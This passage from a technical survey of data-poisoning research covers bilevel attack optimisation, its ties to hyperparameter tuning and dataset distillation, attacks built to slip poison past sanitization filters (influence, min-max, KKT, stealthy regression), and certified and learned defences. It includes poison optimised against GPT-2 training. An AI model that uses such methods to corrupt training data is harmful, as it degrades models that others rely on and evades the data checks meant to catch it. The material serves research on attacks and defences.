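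The experiments compared rewards based on 1, 8 and 96 training steps, each tested after 96 steps of training on the generated text. More steps helped only slightly on average, but only the 96-step reward produced the pattern perfectly, and that took two attempts. The optimizer mattered more. Rewards computed through Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates using past gradients, worked where rewards computed through plain gradient descent failed. This held even when GPT-2 later trained on the text with Adam, so an attacker who unrolls the wrong optimizer may produce data that fail on the victim.

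## The same mathematics in hyperparameter tuning and dataset distillation

Poisoning researchers took most of their methods for differentiating through training from hyperparameter tuning. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the regularization weight or the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent), and tuning is the search for settings that give the lowest loss on validation data. In dataset distillation, researchers use the same derivatives to compress a large training set into a few synthetic examples that train a model almost as well.

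### Three bilevel problems

Tuning a regularization weight $\lambda$, distilling a synthetic dataset $D_s$ and choosing poison $D_p$ look like this side by side:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{tuning:} \quad & \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(D_e, w^*), & w^* &\in \arg\min_w \; L(D_c, w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 \\
\text{distillation:} \quad & \min_{D_s} \; L(D_e, w^*), & w^* &\in \arg\min_w \; L(D_s, w) \\
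\text{poisoning:} \quad & \max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; L(D_e, w^*), & w^* &\in \arg\min_w \; L(D_c \cup D_p, w)
\end{aligned}$$

Write $F$ for the outer loss, $G$ for the training objective with any penalty included, and $u$ for whichever outer variable is in question. If training has converged, the implicit formula is the same for all three:

$$\frac{dF}{du} = -v^\top\,\nabla_u\nabla_w G, \qquad Hv = \nabla F(w^*).$$

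Only the mixed derivative depends on what $u$ is. In the one-parameter regression with the poison $(1,-1)$ and $\lambda=0$, $v$ is $-0.278$ and the mixed derivative for $\lambda$ is 2/3, so the clean loss has a slope of 0.185 in $\lambda$. Its slopes in the poison's label and feature, given earlier, are $-0.278$ and 0.648. A tuner would lower $\lambda$ if it weren't already at zero. Someone who wanted the added point to help would raise its label and lower its feature, and the attacker does the reverse.

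The learning rate doesn't appear in the optimality condition, so a tuner has to unroll training to find its effect. In the same example, starting from $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the derivative of the final $w$ with respect to the learning rate is 1.92 after three steps. After 20 steps it is about two millionths, because by then training has nearly reached the same minimum at any nearby learning rate.

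| | Tuning | Distillation | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer variables | Regularization weights, learning rates | All features of the synthetic examples, often learning rates too | Features of the poisoned points, sometimes labels |
| How many | One to millions | Thousands or more | Thousands or more |
| Clean loss should | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Constraints | A range for each setting | Few examples | A budget, valid inputs, sometimes limits on detectability |
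| Training data | The ordinary training set | Synthetic examples only | Clean and poisoned examples |
| Final training run | The tuner's own | The distiller's, or one that follows the distiller's recipe | The victim's |

The attacker's task is harder than the distiller's because the poisoned model also trains on clean data. In distillation, the synthetic examples supply all the curvature of the training loss, so a few can determine the model, whereas poison has to counteract the influence of every clean point.

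### How the methods spread

Researchers had derived the gradient for regularization weights by the late 1990s, but only for training that had converged to a minimum. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, computed exact gradients for any continuous setting, whether or not training had converged. They did this by running gradient descent with momentum backward. This optimizer keeps a velocity $m$ alongside the parameters and updates both:

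$$m \leftarrow \gamma m - (1-\gamma)\nabla_w L(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta m.$$

To undo a step, the algorithm subtracts $\eta m$ to recover the earlier parameters, evaluates the gradient there, and then solves the first equation for the earlier velocity. That last operation divides by $\gamma$, which magnifies rounding errors. With $\gamma=0.9$, the divisions alone multiply an error by about 38,000 over 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored the digits that each multiplication by $\gamma$ would otherwise discard. This takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, roughly 200 times less memory than storing every parameter vector. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues built on this work, but it had no velocity from which to recover the earlier parameters, so it could undo the steps only approximately.

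Maclaurin and colleagues also treated training data as hyperparameters. Starting from ten blank images, one for each digit, they optimized every pixel to improve performance on 10,000 MNIST validation examples. Reversing the updates would turn this into an attack on a learner with no clean data. When they tuned 800 learning rates for a small network, they used new random starting weights and batches for each gradient so that the schedule wouldn't be fitted to a single run. Later poisoning attacks used the same precaution. Maclaurin and colleagues also found that gradients become uninformative at high learning rates, a problem that Engstrom and colleagues later addressed with smoother training routines.

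In *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient* (2016), Fabian Pedregosa went back to the optimality condition but solved both the training problem and the linear system only approximately. Attacks such as TGDA do the same.

*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) showed that unrolling doesn't require reversible updates. It also studied forward differentiation, which is impractical for an attacker optimizing many pixels but takes little computation for a single regularization weight. Forward differentiation lets the tuner adjust that weight while training continues. In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues extended the bilevel formulation to meta-learning, where the outer problem trains layers shared across tasks and the inner problem trains a separate final layer for each task. In 2020, Lorraine and colleagues used the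 Neumann series to extend implicit differentiation to millions of hyperparameters. Grazzi and colleagues group these methods into two families. Pedregosa's and Lorraine's methods approximate the implicit formula, while Maclaurin's and Franceschi's differentiate the training steps. Most of the poisoning solvers in the last three sections belong to one of these families.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues named dataset distillation in 2018. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) lists later methods that choose synthetic data to match the gradients, training trajectories or distribution of the real data. Gradient matching has since also become a poisoning method.

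Recent work applies the same derivatives to much larger models. Engstrom and colleagues used the metagradients from their poisoning attack to select training data for CLIP, which relates images to text. Their improvement on a standard data-selection benchmark was twice that of the previous best method. The language model Gemma-2B also did better when fine-tuned on the examples they selected than on the full dataset. But for CIFAR-10, their learning-rate schedule only matched one found by grid search, which tries a list of settings. Gradients help most when there are too many variables for a grid, as in data selection and poisoning. The 2026 projects by Driss and colleagues and by Thrush and colleagues, described in the previous section, similarly extend tuning and synthetic data to language models.

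### Keeping the run or surviving a new one

Someone tuning hyperparameters can keep the model from the run with the lowest validation loss, even if the same settings would do worse in another run. An attacker can't choose which trained model is used, because the victim trains a new one, possibly with different starting parameters, data order and architecture.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, measured the cost of not knowing the starting parameters. They optimized 100 synthetic images and the learning rates for ten training steps, repeated three times. The table gives the resulting test accuracy:

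| Training images | Starting parameters | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic | Known | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| 100 synthetic | Random | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| 100 random real | Random | 68.6% | 21.3% |

When the network's initial weights were known, the distilled images often looked like random noise because they encoded information about that particular network as well as the data. Images optimized over many random initializations looked more like real objects.

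Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty with a linear model that takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on $M$ synthetic examples. With the examples as the rows of $X$ and their responses in $y$, the step gives

$$w_1 = \left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{M}X^\top X\right)w_0 + \tfrac{\eta}{M}X^\top y.$$

The matrix in brackets must be zero for $w_1$ to be the same from every start $w_0$. This requires at least as many examples as features, or 784 for MNIST images. Liu and Zhu showed that if ridge regression trains to convergence instead, one example is enough to produce any chosen parameters, because a strongly convex learner converges to the same parameters from any start. A neural network's final parameters may still depend on where training started.

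In the same paper, Wang and colleagues used distillation to attack classifiers that had already been trained. The goal was to make a classifier mistake one category for another after a single training step on the synthetic batch, while still recognizing the rest. They optimized the batch over 2,000 trained networks and tested it on 200 others. On CIFAR-10, it changed far more predictions in the attacked category than mislabelled real images did, but on MNIST some of those simpler attacks worked about as well. The attacker also supplied the whole batch and chose the learning rate. Someone who hijacks the data feed of a continuously learning model might have that much control, but an attacker who adds a few percent of poison to a clean training set has much less.

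A change of architecture can also weaken an attack. In Lu and colleagues' tests, poison designed against logistic regression hardly affected neural networks. Even an attacker who knows the architecture can overfit the validation data. Maclaurin and colleagues suggest the size of the validation set as a rough guide to how many hyperparameters a tuner can usefully optimize. By that standard, an attacker who adjusts hundreds of thousands of pixels against a few hundred validation images is at serious risk of overfitting.

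### A learner that retunes its regularization

Most poisoning attacks treat the learner's hyperparameters as fixed, but the learner may retune them on the poisoned data. In the one-parameter regression, suppose the learner adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ and chooses $\lambda \ge 0$ to minimize the loss on a trusted copy of the clean data. The attacker adds the point $(1,y)$, with $y$ between −3 and 7. Training then gives $w = (5+y)/(6+\lambda)$.

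| Poison's response $y$ | Clean loss with $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda$ after retuning | Clean loss after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.50 | 6 | 0 |
| −3 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |

An attacker who expects $\lambda$ to stay at zero chooses $y=7$, and retuning $\lambda$ then removes all the damage. An attacker who anticipates the retuning chooses $y=-3$, because a penalty that shrinks $w$ can't correct a $w$ that is already too small. The analysis with a fixed $\lambda$ therefore overstates the worst case (2.50 instead of 1.11). Testing $y=7$ on a learner that retunes understates it and makes the learner appear safe.

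Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, formulate this as a problem with two outer objectives and one inner problem:

$$\min_{\lambda} L(D_v, w^*), \quad \max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} A(D_t, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_c \cup D_p, \lambda, w).$$

The learner chooses $\lambda$ using trusted validation data $D_v$, and the attacker maximizes an objective $A$ on target data $D_t$. In a worst-case indiscriminate attack, the attacker knows $D_v$ and maximizes the same validation loss that the learner minimizes. The outer problem then becomes $\min_\lambda \max_{D_p} L(D_v, w^*)$.

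Read literally, this formula means that the learner commits to $\lambda$ before the attacker chooses the poison. In the example, the learner would commit to $\lambda=1$, and the attacker could cause a loss of 1.28 with either extreme response. If the learner instead retunes $\lambda$ after the poison arrives, its loss is at most 1.11.

In practice, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues unroll the training run and update the poison and $\lambda$ together, changing the poison to raise the validation loss and $\lambda$ to lower it. They acknowledge that this may find only a local solution. In the example, a joint search with small, equal steps from $y=3$ and $\lambda=0$ misses $y=-3$ and ends at $y=7$ and $\lambda=6$, where the poison is harmless and both slopes are zero. Stopping at such a point would make learned regularization look more protective than it is.

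Their experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training examples and 500 or 1,000 trusted validation examples. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training examples, or 35% of the training set ($\varepsilon=54\%$). For logistic regression, poisoning sharply raised the test error both without regularization and with a $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation on clean data. A large fixed $\lambda$ limited the increase but reduced accuracy when there was no attack. With a learned $\lambda$, the model was about as accurate on clean data as without regularization, and about as robust to heavy poisoning as with the large fixed value. The learned $\lambda$ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Penalizing absolute parameter values instead of squared ones gave similar protection.

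An earlier version, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), reports results for a neural network that distinguished dogs from fish. The network had 266,433 parameters, and the data comprised 512 training examples and 171 trusted ones. With a weak fixed penalty, the test error rose to 12% when poison made up 16.6% of the training set ($\varepsilon=20\%$). With a learned penalty for each layer, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once poison made up 10% ($\varepsilon=11\%$). The penalties on the second and last layers grew faster than the penalty on the first, which suggests that the attack mainly affected the later layers.

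Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier studies with fixed hyperparameters were too pessimistic about regularization. Their evidence supports this for learners with trusted validation data. Cross-validation on the poisoned set wouldn't give the same protection, because the data used to choose $\lambda$ would also contain poison. More trusted data didn't always help, since the attacker in these tests could see them too. With a learned $\lambda$, test error was higher with a larger validation set on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but lower on CIFAR-10.

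The same group's 2026 paper, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, also has two outer objectives, but both belong to the attacker, who wants to do damage and avoid detection.

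## Minimax attacks that respect data sanitization

To avoid detection, an attacker must get poisoned points past data sanitization, which removes anomalous-looking points before training. If the attacker knows the removal rule, it becomes a constraint in the outer problem, where every poisoned point must lie in the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, which here contains the points that the rule would keep.

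### Filters as feasible sets

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) study five sanitization rules in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Under each rule, the learner fits an anomaly detector to the whole training set, scores each point, and removes the highest-scoring share of each class.

| Rule | Anomaly score of a point |
|---|---|
| Sphere (or L2) | Distance from the centre of its class |
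| Slab | Distance from the centre of its class, measured only along the line between the two class centres |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | Distance from a low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

The sphere and slab rules can give different results for the same point. Suppose the negative class has its centre at $(0,0)$ and the positive class at $(4,0)$. A negative point at $(0,5)$ is 5 units from its class centre, so a sphere of radius 3 excludes it. The slab rule keeps it, because its projection onto the line between the centres falls on the negative centre.

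Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish fixed feasible sets from data-dependent ones. A list of permitted words gives a fixed set, as does an oracle that knows the true class centres. No real learner has such an oracle, but an attack that succeeds against it suggests that learners who know less are also vulnerable. A realistic learner estimates the centres from data that include the poison, so an attacker can shift the centres and move the feasible set.

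### An upper bound on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues looked for an upper bound on the test loss that any attack could cause. Their derivation has three steps:

1. If the training set is large and the model suitably regularized, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. The loss on the clean data is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, because no point has a negative loss.
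3. If the filter removes few important clean points, the learner ends up with nearly the same model as if it had kept all of them.

With $n$ clean points, the worst test loss is then approximately at most

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_w \; \frac1n L(D_c \cup D_p, w).$$

This is the zero-sum version of the poisoning game. Only the second step always holds, so $M$ is an approximate certificate whose validity depends on the other two steps. The third step also excludes attackers who cause the filter to delete useful clean data.

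Computing $M$ directly would require a search over whole poisoned sets. Exchanging the maximum and the minimum lets the attacker see the model before choosing the poison, which can only raise the value. It also simplifies the attacker's choice, since the best response to a known model is to repeat the single feasible point with the highest loss. Hence

$$M \le \min_w U(w), \qquad U(w) = \frac1n L(D_c, w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(w; x, y).$$

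Every $w$ gives a bound on $M$, and minimizing $U$ gives the tightest one. If the loss is convex in $w$, so is $U$, whatever the shape of the feasible set. The minimization therefore has no poor local minima, unlike the bilevel problem.

In the one-parameter regression, let the attacker add one point with $x=1$ and a response $y$ between −1 and 1. With total losses instead of averages,

$$U(w) = 2.5\,(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12\,(|w|+1)^2.$$

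The clean model, $w=1$, gives a bound of 2, and minimizing over $w$ lowers it to 1.667, at $w=2/3$. This minimum equals the total loss after training on the most damaging response, $y=-1$, so exchanging the maximum and minimum does not loosen the bound here. But the bound is six times the clean loss, which is only 0.278. The rest of the bound is the loss on the poison, so the bound is tight only when the trained model fits the poison well.

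### Computing the bound and an attack together

Steinhardt and colleagues minimize $U$ with an online learning algorithm. In each round, it finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model $w$ and records $U(w)$. It then updates the model using the gradient of the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times that point's loss. After $\varepsilon n$ rounds, the lowest recorded value, $U^*$, is the upper bound, and the points found form a candidate attack.

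For a linear classifier and a sphere of radius $r_y$ around the class centre $\mu_y$, the highest-loss point with label $y = \pm 1$ is

$$x = \mu_y - r_y\,y\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The selected poisoning point lies on the edge of the sphere, in the direction that most favours the wrong label. In the regression example with $y$ between −1 and 1, plain gradient steps of size 0.1 from $w=1$ give bounds of 2, 1.72 and 1.675, and the attack selects $y=-1$ in every round.

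The algorithm's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Its loss in each round is $U(w)$, because it faces the worst point for its current model, so its average loss is at least $U^*$. The best model in hindsight is the model $\tilde w$ that minimizes the loss on the clean data and the whole candidate attack. It follows that

$$U^* - \frac1n L(D_c \cup D_p, \tilde w) \le \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}.$$

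For standard algorithms, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the right side shrinks as the dataset grows. The candidate attack then comes close to maximizing the total loss. A larger dataset doesn't reduce the part of the bound that comes from the poison's own loss, so the candidate attack may still be harmless, like the poison $(0,3)$ in the discussion of zero-sum games.

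### Certificates for images and text

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to SVMs protected by the sphere and slab rules. Hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point, so an upper bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate. With oracle centres and $\varepsilon=30\%$, the upper bound on error was 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks they considered raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

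The IMDB film review dataset was much more vulnerable. At $\varepsilon=3\%$, the candidate attack raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant word features, which let an attacker do more damage without leaving the feasible set.

When the learner estimates the centres from poisoned data, the feasible set depends on the whole attack. The best response to a known model may no longer be a single repeated point, and the guarantee about the candidate attack fails because the average of two feasible attacks may be infeasible. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets for $\varepsilon$ up to 5%. At 30%, an attack that moved the centres raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%, above the oracle's bound of 7%. A certificate for a filter with fixed centres therefore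 gives little assurance about one that learns its centres from heavily poisoned data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) pursues exact certificates, assuming that poisoning doesn't change the order of the training samples.

### Why two distinct points suffice

The sphere and slab rules are two of the five sanitization rules. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the learner uses wants the poison to pass all five, and Koh and colleagues found that placing many poisoned points in the same spot helps.

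For a two-class SVM or logistic regression with a fixed feasible set that is convex within each class, any model that an attacker can produce with some number of poisoned points can provably also be produced with no more points placed at only two distinct locations, one per class.

The argument for an SVM starts from the optimality condition, which depends on the poison only through the sum of its gradients. A poisoned point that violates the margin contributes $-yx$ to that sum. Two positive points at $(0,4)$ and $(2,0)$ contribute $-(2,4)$ in total, and so do two copies of their average, $(1,2)$. The average also violates the margin, because the margin is linear in $x$, and it is feasible, because the feasible set is convex. The attacker can merge all the positive points this way, and all the negative ones too. A point exactly on the margin may contribute only part of its gradient, so the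 theorem allows fractional numbers of copies.

In logistic regression, badly classified points have larger gradients, so the merged point is a weighted average. Koh and colleagues show that the merged point's gradient is large enough that the attacker needs no extra copies. For an SVM with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ distinct points are enough.

Clustering helps the poison pass three of the filters. Copies are each other's nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour rule gives them a score of zero. A cluster can also shift the SVD subspace toward itself, and it makes the model used by the loss rule more likely to fit the poison. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

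The sphere and slab rules are harder to fool in this way because a small amount of poison barely moves the class centres. If an attacker with $\varepsilon=3\%$ puts all the poison in one of two equally large classes, it makes up 5.7% of that class and moves the centre by 5.7% of its original distance from the poison cluster. Koh and colleagues therefore compute both feasible sets from the clean data and require the poison to stay inside them.

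### Adding the filters to the attacks

The influence attack of Koh and colleagues uses the hypergradient from implicit differentiation. After each step, it projects every poisoned point back to the nearest feasible point. Concentrating the poisoned points at two distinct locations reduces each step to two gradients and two projections, from 124 of each on their Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training emails.

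Word counts complicate the projection because they must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues optimize fractional counts and then round each at random, so that 0.5 becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average stays at 0.5, but the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Over thousands of words, this increase can push a point outside the sphere. They therefore constrain the expected squared distance after rounding, which can be written as a set of linear constraints.

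The min-max attack of Koh and colleagues improves on the candidate attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, which repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the learner may fit the clean data and leave these points misclassified, so they do little damage and the loss rule removes them. The min-max attack also requires the poison to have low loss under a decoy model, chosen in advance for its high test error. Poison that the current model fits badly but the decoy fits well pulls training toward the decoy.

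The experiments used SVMs with $\varepsilon=3\%$ and filters that were fitted to the poisoned data and removed 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues ran the five filters separately and judged each attack by its result against the most effective filter. Without poisoning, the error on Enron was 2.9%. The simpler versions in the table are an influence attack with spread-out points and ordinary rounding, and a min-max attack without the decoy constraint.

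| Attack on Enron | Test error, simpler version | Full version | Full version, test data unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | At most 11% | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Min-max | 10.0% | 23.7% | 19.0% |

An appendix gives 23% for the influence attack instead of 18.3%. A third attack, which uses the KKT conditions to steer training toward a decoy, reached about the same error as min-max. On IMDB, the attacks raised the error from 12% to 29%. The influence attack was too slow for that dataset, which has 25,000 reviews and 89,527 word features. Even on Enron, it took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, while min-max reached 23% in 28 minutes.

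The headline figures are for an attacker who sees the test data, so the last column better reflects ordinary indiscriminate attacks. The influence attack lost nearly half its effect without the test set because it had optimized the test loss directly.

The min-max attack also raised the error of an SVM on all ten MNIST digits from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss rule. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a zero-sum attack at the same $\varepsilon$ hardly affected MNIST classifiers. Koh and colleagues let the attacker choose labels as well as images and added the decoy constraint, so the choice of objective probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An attack that only flipped labels was also weak in Koh and colleagues' experiments, raising the Enron error by just 2 percentage points even against the sphere rule alone.

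The image datasets that Steinhardt and colleagues had certified were more resistant to attack. The influence attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on dogs and fish and had no appreciable effect on ones and sevens. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more features and the classes are harder to separate with a linear model, but they leave the question open.

Part of the vulnerability comes from the training loss. If the learner directly minimized the number of training errors, poisoning could add at most as many errors on the clean data as there are poisoned points, or 3 percentage points at $\varepsilon=3\%$. A convex loss sets no such limit, because a single badly fitted point can have a very large loss. But minimizing errors directly is computationally hard, and Koh and colleagues warn that an attacker could push training into a bad local minimum if the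 learner used a bounded substitute.

Stronger regularization generally made the Enron SVM more vulnerable under the sphere rule, because the model became less able to fit both the clean data and the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that regularization was protective, but their learner chose its regularization using trusted data and had no filter. Stronger regularization sometimes helped the loss rule catch poison designed for a different setting. Of the five filters, the loss rule was the most sensitive to the attacker's mistakes. When the learner trained for only one pass or used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, the loss rule removed much of the damage, while the other four filters still failed.

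Trusted data would give the learner a reference that the attacker can't shift. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a statistical test that uses some clean data to detect even subtle clean-label poison. No one knows yet how much clean data such a test needs.

### Trading damage for stealth in regression

A fixed feasible set treats a point just inside the boundary as completely safe. An attacker who doesn't know the filter may prefer to treat the risk of detection as a matter of degree. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* expresses this with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

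$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \alpha\,L(D_v, w^*) - (1-\alpha)\,R(D_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_c \cup D_p, w).$$

Here $D_v$ is validation data and $R$ is the risk of detection. At $\alpha=1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on stealth.

To define $R$, the paper shifts the clean regression line up and down by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the clean data's errors, and multiplies the poison's average losses under the two shifted lines. For one point at a vertical distance $r$ from the clean line,

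$$R = \tfrac14\,(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2.$$

The risk is zero at a distance of $\sigma$, where many clean points also lie, and it grows quickly farther out. A simpler measure, the poison's loss under the clean model, would pull points onto the line. The two terms in the objective can differ greatly in scale, so the attack rescales them. Without rescaling, points in a synthetic example jumped from extreme outliers at $\alpha=1$ to ordinary-looking points at $\alpha=0.6$, with nothing in between.

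The experiments covered linear regression on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, and small neural networks on two of them. Poison replaced up to 45% of the training set ($\varepsilon=82\%$), which the paper justifies with the example of sensors that share a vulnerability. The attacker knew the model but not the defence. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an unprotected model, but existing defences mostly failed against them. At $\alpha=0.1$, most defences produced a larger test error than training on the poisoned data with no defence.

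One of these defences, TRIM, repeatedly trains on the points with the smallest errors. If enough poison is close to the clean data, the model shifts toward the poison and the clean points have the larger errors, so TRIM deletes the clean points instead of the poison. The experimental settings may have made the defences look worse than they are, because the filters removed 40% of the data regardless of how much was poisoned.

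The paper's own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of how much data is poisoned. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each point a predicted response $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for that prediction. Poisoned points that don't fit the clean data increase the estimated noise and therefore $s$, so the filter accepts a wider range of responses instead of discarding more clean points. BayesClean accepts responses within $0.5s$ of the prediction, flags those between $0.5s$ and $1.5s$, and rejects the rest. The printed formula differs from this description because it compares $|y|$ with $|\mu + cs|$, which gives a band around zero instead of the prediction.

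BayesClean roughly matched the other defences when there was little poison and beat most of them when poison exceeded 20–30% of the training set, including against stealthy attacks. In the experiments it removed the points it flagged, so a band of $0.5s$ keeps only 38% of the clean data if the clean errors are normally distributed and $s$ is accurate. The attacks were not designed to counter BayesClean. Their risk term draws poison to a distance of $\sigma$ from the clean line, but an attacker who knew the rule could aim for half that distance.

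## Steering training toward a chosen model

In a model-targeted attack, the attacker tries to make training produce one particular bad model, whereas the decoy model in the min-max attack of Koh and colleagues only restricts which points the attacker may add. Targeting a model splits the bilevel problem into two tasks, choosing a target model $w^\dagger$ with high test error and finding poisoned data that make training end there. Mei and Zhu's attacker also had a target, but would stop short of it when getting closer took too much effort. Where training ended therefore still depended on the data, and Mei and Zhu had to differentiate through training.

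### What a fixed target simplifies

In the bilevel problem, the trained model moves whenever the attacker changes the poison. With a fixed target, the attacker only needs $w^\dagger$ to satisfy the learner's optimality condition on the mixed data:

$$\nabla_w L(D_c, w^\dagger) + \sum_{z \in D_p} \nabla_w \ell(w^\dagger; z) = 0.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the poison, so the attacker computes it once. The gradients of the poisoned points then have to cancel it. If $r$ is the left side for some candidate poison, the attacker can minimize $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$, whose derivative with respect to one poisoned point is

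$$r^\top\,\nabla_z\nabla_w \ell(w^\dagger; z).$$

The hypergradient contains the same mixed second derivative, but computing it also requires a newly trained model and a product with the inverse Hessian, neither of which the attacker needs here. Mehra and Hamm's penalty method uses the same squared gradient, but must search over the model's parameters as well as the poison.

In the one-parameter regression, suppose the target is $w=0$ and the attacker can add copies of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. At $w=0$ the clean gradient is −5 and each copy of $(1,-1)$ adds 1, so five copies cancel it. With four copies, $r$ is −1 and the curvature of the mixed data is 9, so training ends at $w=1/9$.

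If the training loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least $m > 0$ in every direction, the clean and poison gradients only need to nearly cancel at the target model. The trained model then lies within $\|r\|/m$ of the target, where $r$ is the gradient that remains there. Without convexity this bound can fail, because training may end at a different model where the gradients also cancel.

### The KKT attack

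Koh and colleagues' KKT attack is named after the optimality conditions it uses. The decoy parameters it targets must have high test error but also fairly low loss on the clean data. Otherwise, another model would fit the mixed data better, and training would produce that model instead.

To find decoys, Koh and colleagues train a clean model $w_c$ and pick out the test examples on which its loss exceeds a threshold. (An appendix applies the threshold to the loss after flipping the label.) They flip the labels of these examples, add several copies of each to the clean data, and retrain. If $D_f$ is the set of added copies and $w^\dagger$ the retrained model, then, leaving regularization aside,

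$$L(D_c, w^\dagger) \le L(D_c, w_c) + L(D_f, w_c).$$

This holds because $w^\dagger$ fits $D_c$ and $D_f$ together at least as well as $w_c$ does, and its loss on $D_f$ can't be negative. The clean model has a low loss on an example it misclassified once the label is flipped, so the last term should be small.

The flipped examples serve only to produce a target, so they can exceed the attacker's budget or fail the filters. For the Enron spam data, Koh and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of copies to get 99 candidate decoys. They dropped every candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48. They then computed poison for each remaining decoy and kept the most damaging poison.

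Computing the poison is fast for an SVM. Since two distinct points are enough, the attacker needs only a position $x_+$ for the positive points, a position $x_-$ for the negative ones, and the numbers of copies $n_+$ and $n_-$. Under hinge loss, a point that violates the margin has gradient $-yx$, so

$$r = g - n_+ x_+ + n_- x_-,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss and the regularization term at the decoy. For fixed numbers of copies, $r$ is linear in the two positions. Minimizing $\|r\|^2$ over a convex feasible set is then a convex problem, which standard solvers can solve to global optimality. The attacker also requires that neither point lie beyond the margin under the decoy, since the gradient formula would fail there. Koh and colleagues repeated the calculation for seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes.

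As in the min-max attack, the attacker can get past the loss rule by limiting each poisoned point's loss under the decoy, because the trained model should end up close to the decoy.

On Enron, with $\varepsilon=3\%$, the KKT attack reached a test error of 22.5%. It passed 17% after 27 seconds, far sooner than the influence attack. When the attacker didn't know the test data, the error was 16.5%. The trained model didn't have to match the decoy for the attack to work, and missing an ambitious decoy sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one.

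With logistic loss, the problem is no longer convex. In a one-parameter model with target $w=1$, a poisoned point with feature $x$ and label 1 has gradient $-x/(1+e^x)$, which is the feature multiplied by an S-shaped function of itself. If the attacker needs this gradient to equal 0.5, the solution is $x\approx-0.74$, but gradient descent from $x=3$ moves $x$ upward. The point's gradient then rises from −0.14 toward zero and never becomes positive. Under hinge loss the gradient is $-x$ for every $x$ below 1, and the attacker can solve for $x=-0.5$ directly.

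An attacker can still use local methods on the logistic version. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses them to extend the KKT attack to any differentiable loss and calls the result Gradient Canceling.

### Adding one point at a time

The KKT attack needs the number of poisoned points in advance, and the attacker has to rerun it for every new budget. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, build the poisoned set one point at a time:

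1. Train a model $w_t$ on the clean data and the poison chosen so far.
2. Find the allowed point $z_t$ with the largest loss gap, $\ell(w_t; z) - \ell(w^\dagger; z)$.
3. Add $z_t$ to the poison and return to the first step.

The attacker can stop when the budget runs out, when the model is inaccurate enough, or when the largest loss gap falls below a tolerance. The last condition means that no allowed point has a much higher loss under the current model than under the target. For an SVM, Suya and colleagues show that a small gap also means the two models have similar parameters.

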